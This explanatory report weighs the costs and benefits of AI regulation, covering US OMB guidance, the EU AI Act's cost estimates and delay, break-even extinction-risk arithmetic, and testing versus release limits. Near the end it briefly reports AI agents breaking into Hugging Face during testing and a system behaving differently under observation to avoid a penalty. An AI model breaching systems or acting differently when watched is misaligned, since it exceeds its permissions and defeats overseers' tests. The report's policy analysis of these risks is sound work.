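The United States has had an official method for analysing AI rules since OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06, 2020). An agency must first explain what problem it wants to solve and consider alternatives such as voluntary standards. It should then analyse each option along the lines of Circular A-4, reporting effects in both money and physical units, such as accidents avoided.

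OMB also told agencies to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people on certain roads each year and self-driving cars would kill 60. An agency that looked only at the 60 deaths might ban the cars, and 40 more people would die each year. This instruction addresses Sunstein's worry about benefits that people don't see. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI agent, which may do things that no earlier system did. For such cases, OMB asked agencies to evaluate the risks and costs of not using the AI.

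OMB's guidance leans against regulation. It warns agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard" and to consider how any rule would affect innovation. It also focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, so it barely covers the general-purpose models that now cause most concern. Yet OMB acknowledges in a technical appendix that an AI system may pursue its goals in ways people did not intend. For riskier systems, OMB asked agencies to consider how people would detect a failure and what means of control they would have. An agency that wanted to regulate against loss of control could cite those passages.

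Agencies made little use of it. OMB asked them to submit plans by May 2021, but the Center for American Progress's *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have replied in detail. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) is one sentence stating that the department has no information to give.

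Nothing appears to have replaced the 2020 guidance. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers the government's own use of AI, which the 2020 guidance left out. An agency writing an AI rule today would probably have to combine the 2003 circular, the 2020 guidance and the ten-for-one order.

### What the European Commission priced

The European Commission normally prepares an impact assessment for major laws it proposes, so it estimated the costs of the AI Act before legislators voted on it. The act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies must test and document these systems, keep records and arrange human oversight. The costs in the table come from the Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial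 Intelligence*.

| Effect | Official estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000 to €7,000 per application, once |
| Continuing costs, mainly human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 per application each year |
| Checking that the system complies | €3,000 to €7,500 per application, once |
| Auditing a company's quality management system | €1,000 to €2,000 a day |
| National and EU authorities | 1 to 25 full-time staff per country, and 5 at EU level |
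| Fewer injuries and less discrimination | No money value |
| Legal certainty and public trust | No money value |

The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system is priced at €170,000, so the cost in the first row adds about 4%. It estimated that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, and it expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave an early draft of the analysis a negative opinion, then accepted a revised version in 2021.

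Critics thought the costs were much higher. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation claimed that the act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's supporting study, replied that the critics had misused the study's figures. They seemed to have applied a 17% compliance cost to all investment in AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. If 10% of investment goes to such systems, that correction alone cuts the estimate from €30 billion to €3 billion. The 17% also included the cost of anything companies would have done without the law.

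The critics had a better point about quality management systems, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most AI companies already had such a system, and said that including it would be misleading. Leaving it out is reasonable for a large manufacturer, but a start-up without such a system would pay many times the amounts in the table. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, confirm that the Commission excluded some categories of cost that its supporting study had counted.

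The supporting study also had gaps. According to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, it counted only the cost of compliance and left out price rises for consumers, the loss of any useful systems that the act prohibits, and changes in public trust. Without a value for the benefits, the Commission could not say whether they exceeded the costs. It could have given a break-even figure and let readers judge whether it was plausible. At the highest cost estimate of €500 million, the act would pay for itself if it prevented harm worth about €1.10 for each of the EU's 450 million people.

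These figures provide little information about powerful AI. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after the Commission had finished its estimate. The estimate therefore omits the part of the act that matters most for systems such as Claude and ChatGPT.

### The estimates behind the delay

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI, arguing that governments were late in appointing authorities and that technical standards were not ready. Companies would have had to comply before they knew how, which would have raised their costs. The change took effect in July 2026. Most of the duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, start in August 2028.

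The savings the Commission advertised mostly concern changes other than the delay. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises up to €5 billion in lower administrative costs by 2029 from a package of changes to several digital laws. Eunews (2025) reports savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler documentation for smaller companies. Neither figure isolates the effect of the delay. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the package for lacking a comprehensive impact assessment and relying on one-sided estimates of savings.

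A fuller analysis would have included what Europeans lose during the delay. If the duties would have prevented €300 million of harm a year, for example by catching software that unfairly rejects job applicants, a 16-month delay would allow €400 million of harm. The delay is worthwhile only if it saves companies more than that. The loss could be much smaller, because duties without standards or authorities might have protected few people.

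### A break-even case

Official analysis is even scarcer for the most serious AI risks. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, wrote that no public regulatory analysis had tried to value rules against misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend). Break-even analysis is a natural place to start, since nobody knows how much a rule would reduce the risk.

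Suppose a rule on powerful AI costs the United States $10 billion a year, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would kill all 340 million Americans. The example values a statistical life at $13 million, close to the $13.2 million that the Department of Transportation adopted for 2023. Then

loss from the disaster = 340 million × $13 million = $4,420 trillion

required cut in yearly risk = $10 billion ÷ $4,420 trillion = about 1 in 440,000.

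The rule costs each American about $29 a year, so a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would seem to justify it.

But the $10 billion may leave out most of the cost. Suppose AI's yearly benefit to the country grows by $900 billion each year, about 3% of the American economy, and the rule keeps AI about five weeks behind where it would be without the rule. The country then loses roughly $90 billion a year in delayed benefits. This raises the total cost to $100 billion, so the rule must cut the yearly risk by about 1 in 44,000 to justify its cost.

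John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, has argued against heavy regulation of AI since 2010, partly because society would lose some of AI's benefits. He thinks AI could also help people understand and manage the dangers of other new technologies. The lost benefits might include lives saved by faster medical research. If that research would have saved 5,000 Americans a year, losing it would cost $65 billion a year, valuing each life at $13 million.

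Whether 1 in 44,000 is a demanding target depends on the size of the initial risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the years it covers.

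| Whose estimate | Average yearly risk | Share the rule must remove if it costs $10 billion | Share if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 46% |
| AI specialists | About 1 in 2,600 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Ord | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% |

A cheap rule that reduces the risk even slightly can pass a cost-benefit test under any of these estimates. An expensive rule passes easily under Ord's estimate, but under the superforecasters' estimate it would have to remove almost half the risk, which few rules could do. The dispute over probabilities therefore matters most for expensive rules, such as those that slow AI down.

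People should also make the same assumptions about AI when estimating its dangers and its benefits. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology has reason to think the danger is small, but should not count a benefit of $90 billion a year from getting it five weeks sooner. Someone who fears systems powerful enough to kill everybody should accept that such systems could bring enormous benefits if they were safe.

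### Why the result is fragile

The $4,420 trillion is nearly 150 times the yearly output of the American economy, so nobody could pay it. A person who pays $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would, by the same arithmetic, pay $1.3 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance, which most people could not afford. This is a serious objection to using the figure for a rule that would greatly reduce the risk. It matters less for a rule that cuts the risk by 1 in 440,000 for $29 a person, because those amounts are within the usual range.

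Counting extinction as 340 million separate deaths also understates the loss. Extinction would kill everyone else in the world too, and Livermore adds that it would prevent all future lives, which the value of a statistical life does not cover. If an analyst counted those losses, an even smaller reduction in risk would justify regulation.

Extinction may also be the wrong disaster to analyse. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND Corporation report, examines how AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. It considers this extremely difficult but does not rule it out, and says people would probably have time to notice and respond. If the realistic worst case is instead a disaster that kills one million Americans, the loss would be $13 trillion. To justify its cost, the $10 billion rule would then have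 to cut the yearly risk by at least 1 in 1,300, and the $100 billion rule by at least 1 in 130. The choice of which disaster to analyse affects the result far more than the exact value placed on a life.

Nobody can measure whether a rule achieves any of these reductions. Years would almost certainly pass without extinction whether the rule cut the yearly risk by 1 in 440,000 or did nothing. This makes almost any rule easy to justify. If the government forced AI companies to post safety slogans on their websites at a cost of $1 million a year, the rule would only have to reduce the yearly risk by 1 in 4.4 billion, and a supporter could always claim that it might.

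The best defence against this is to require officials to say which disaster the rule would prevent, what would happen without the rule, and at which step it would stop the disaster. Similarly, Phillips-Robins would have agencies publish a full written explanation with their numbers, and he urges them to be wary when the result depends on a very small chance of an enormous loss.

A rule can also make things worse. It might push development to a country with less careful developers, or leave one or two companies in control of the most capable systems. Suppose the $10 billion rule cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 100,000 if it works and raises it by the same amount if it backfires.

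| Chance it works | Chance it backfires | Expected cut in yearly risk | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1 in 200,000 | $22 billion |
| 50% | 10% | 1 in 250,000 | $18 billion |
| 50% | 30% | 1 in 500,000 | $9 billion |

In the last row, the rule's benefits no longer cover its cost, although it is still more likely to help than to harm. If the rule cost $100 billion, its benefits would be less than its cost in every row.

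### How much to spend

Some researchers think the case for action survives these doubts. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine published estimates to get a risk of about 1.85% per decade. They expect the package to lower this by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion and 330 million Americans,

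American lives saved on average = 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million = at least 181,500.

At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays immediately and the benefit comes ten years later. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the argument does not depend on valuing future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider this important because voters would reject policies that imposed huge costs on them for the sake of people who may never exist.

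The calculation is cautious in using a low value for life and a high discount rate, but its assumption that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points is much less secure. Shulman and Thornley call this figure a low bar and do not derive it from any one measure. The package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points, but that would mean removing more than a quarter of the total risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI in a single decade.

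Shulman and Thornley's analysis is also less informative about regulating AI than it seems. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion of costs they list. That money would pay for research, so the listed costs leave out any benefits society would lose if a rule slowed AI down. On their cautious assumptions, the AI spending would break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. They can defend the pandemic spending without forecasting an unprecedented event, because they can use the $16 trillion cost of Covid-19 and history suggests about one such pandemic a century. They can't defend the AI spending in the same way, because there is no such record of AI disasters.

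In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's output per head. Jones's model weighs lost consumption now against a better chance of survival. He concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year, about $300 billion, to reduce the risk can be justified without counting benefits to future generations.

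The result depends on whether spending more would reduce the risk. If the risk is high but no known research would reduce it, the best amount to spend may be close to nothing. The comparison with Covid-19 is also imperfect, because good evidence showed by early 2020 that the virus was killing people, and staying at home clearly reduced its spread.

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones studied when a society should stop developing AI. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. A person who gains equally from every doubling of income would continue development for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in return for an income about 55 times as high. A person who values extra income less as they grow richer would stop much sooner if that value fell faster than in the first case. Two people who agree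 on every probability can therefore still disagree about regulation, because they differ on how much extra income is worth to someone who already has plenty.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the probabilities that all these calculations need. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to estimate a probability. One is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, and another is to work from a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to estimate the risk from an asteroid. But AI has caused no past extinctions, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Only personal judgement remains, and a good record of forecasting elections does not prove that someone can forecast an event that has never happened.

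Shulman and Thornley themselves provide some evidence for this criticism. They note that in one survey, small changes to a question's wording had an implausibly large effect on machine learning researchers' forecasts of AI progress. They reply that estimates need not be accurate if the risk only has to exceed some low value. This reply works for a $10 billion rule, which passes under very different estimates in the earlier table, but not for a $100 billion rule, where the result depends on whose estimate an official accepts.

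Phillips-Robins takes the opposite view from Narayanan and Kapoor. He accepts Milton Friedman's argument that choices imply probabilities, and adds one about betting. An official who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an AI disaster happens, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 to get back exactly $1. To avoid such losses, she has to keep her probabilities consistent. But consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong. An official who gives a disaster a 90% chance and one who gives it a 0.001% chance can both avoid these losses.

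Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be useful across a wide range of estimates of the risk, including very low ones, and oppose costly restrictions that make sense only if the risk is high. This is good advice if the policies they favour are enough. But if the danger is as large as Ord thinks, a government that waits for agreement before imposing restrictions may wait too long.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn about that kind of delay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy should follow evidence, but argue that a high standard of proof can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and decide what to publish. Tobacco companies once used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, while paying for research that made the science look unsettled. Casper and his colleagues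 therefore list 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence, such as making developers report incidents and protecting employees who disclose dangers.

### Rules that produce information and rules that set limits

These disagreements matter less for a rule meant mainly to find out how dangerous AI is. Such a rule might require developers to report serious incidents, test their models for dangerous abilities, or let outside auditors inspect their safety measures. A limit, by contrast, stops a developer from training a model above a certain size or from releasing it.

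| | Reporting, testing and audits | Limits on training or release |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Staff time, testing and exposure of trade secrets | Delayed products and research |
| If AI proves safe | Repeal ends most of the cost | Repeal lets work resume, but lost time and departed staff may not return |
| If AI proves dangerous | Prevents harm only if someone acts on the results | Can prevent harm directly |
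| What the regulator learns | Which failures occur, what models can do, and whether companies keep their promises | Little about systems that nobody builds, but more if release happens in stages |

No government appears to have published a comparison of what the two kinds of rule would cost for the most capable models, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. Preventing its release costs $100 billion in lost benefits. Testing costs $1 billion, detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time. The government blocks any model that fails.

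| Loss if a dangerous model gets out | Expected cost of doing nothing | Of blocking release now | Of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | $150 billion | $100 billion | $45 billion |
| $30 trillion | $1,500 billion | $100 billion | $315 billion |

With the smaller loss, testing is clearly best because it avoids most unnecessary bans. With the larger loss, an immediate block is better because the test misses one dangerous model in five. Testing and blocking have the same expected cost when the possible loss is about $8.5 trillion. If the test caught 98% of dangerous models, testing would be better even for a possible loss of $30 trillion, with an expected cost of about $45 billion. A government that is unsure whether to impose limits therefore has a strong reason to pay for better tests.

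The example also assumes that the test comes before the damage. The agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule about public release would not have prevented the break-in. Tests can also mislead. Shulman and Thornley cite a case in which an artificial system behaved differently under observation to avoid a penalty. If a model can do the same, a good test result doesn't show how it behaves outside the test.

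Reversibility sometimes favours the stricter rule. A government can later lift a ban on releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), but nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them and thousands of people have copied them. A temporary limit therefore preserves the choice of whether to release such a model, while a reporting rule may not. Reversibility favours the lighter reporting rule when a model runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it if reports reveal a problem.

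Information also has to reach someone who can use it. In the table, testing is valuable only because the government blocks models that fail. A regulator without that power would pay $1 billion and still face nearly all of the original risk. Officials may learn a great deal from the White House's unpublished testing scheme, but outside researchers can't check its methods or learn from its results. A reporting rule would be more useful for later decisions if it stated in advance which results would lead to a limit, who would impose the limit and when it would expire.
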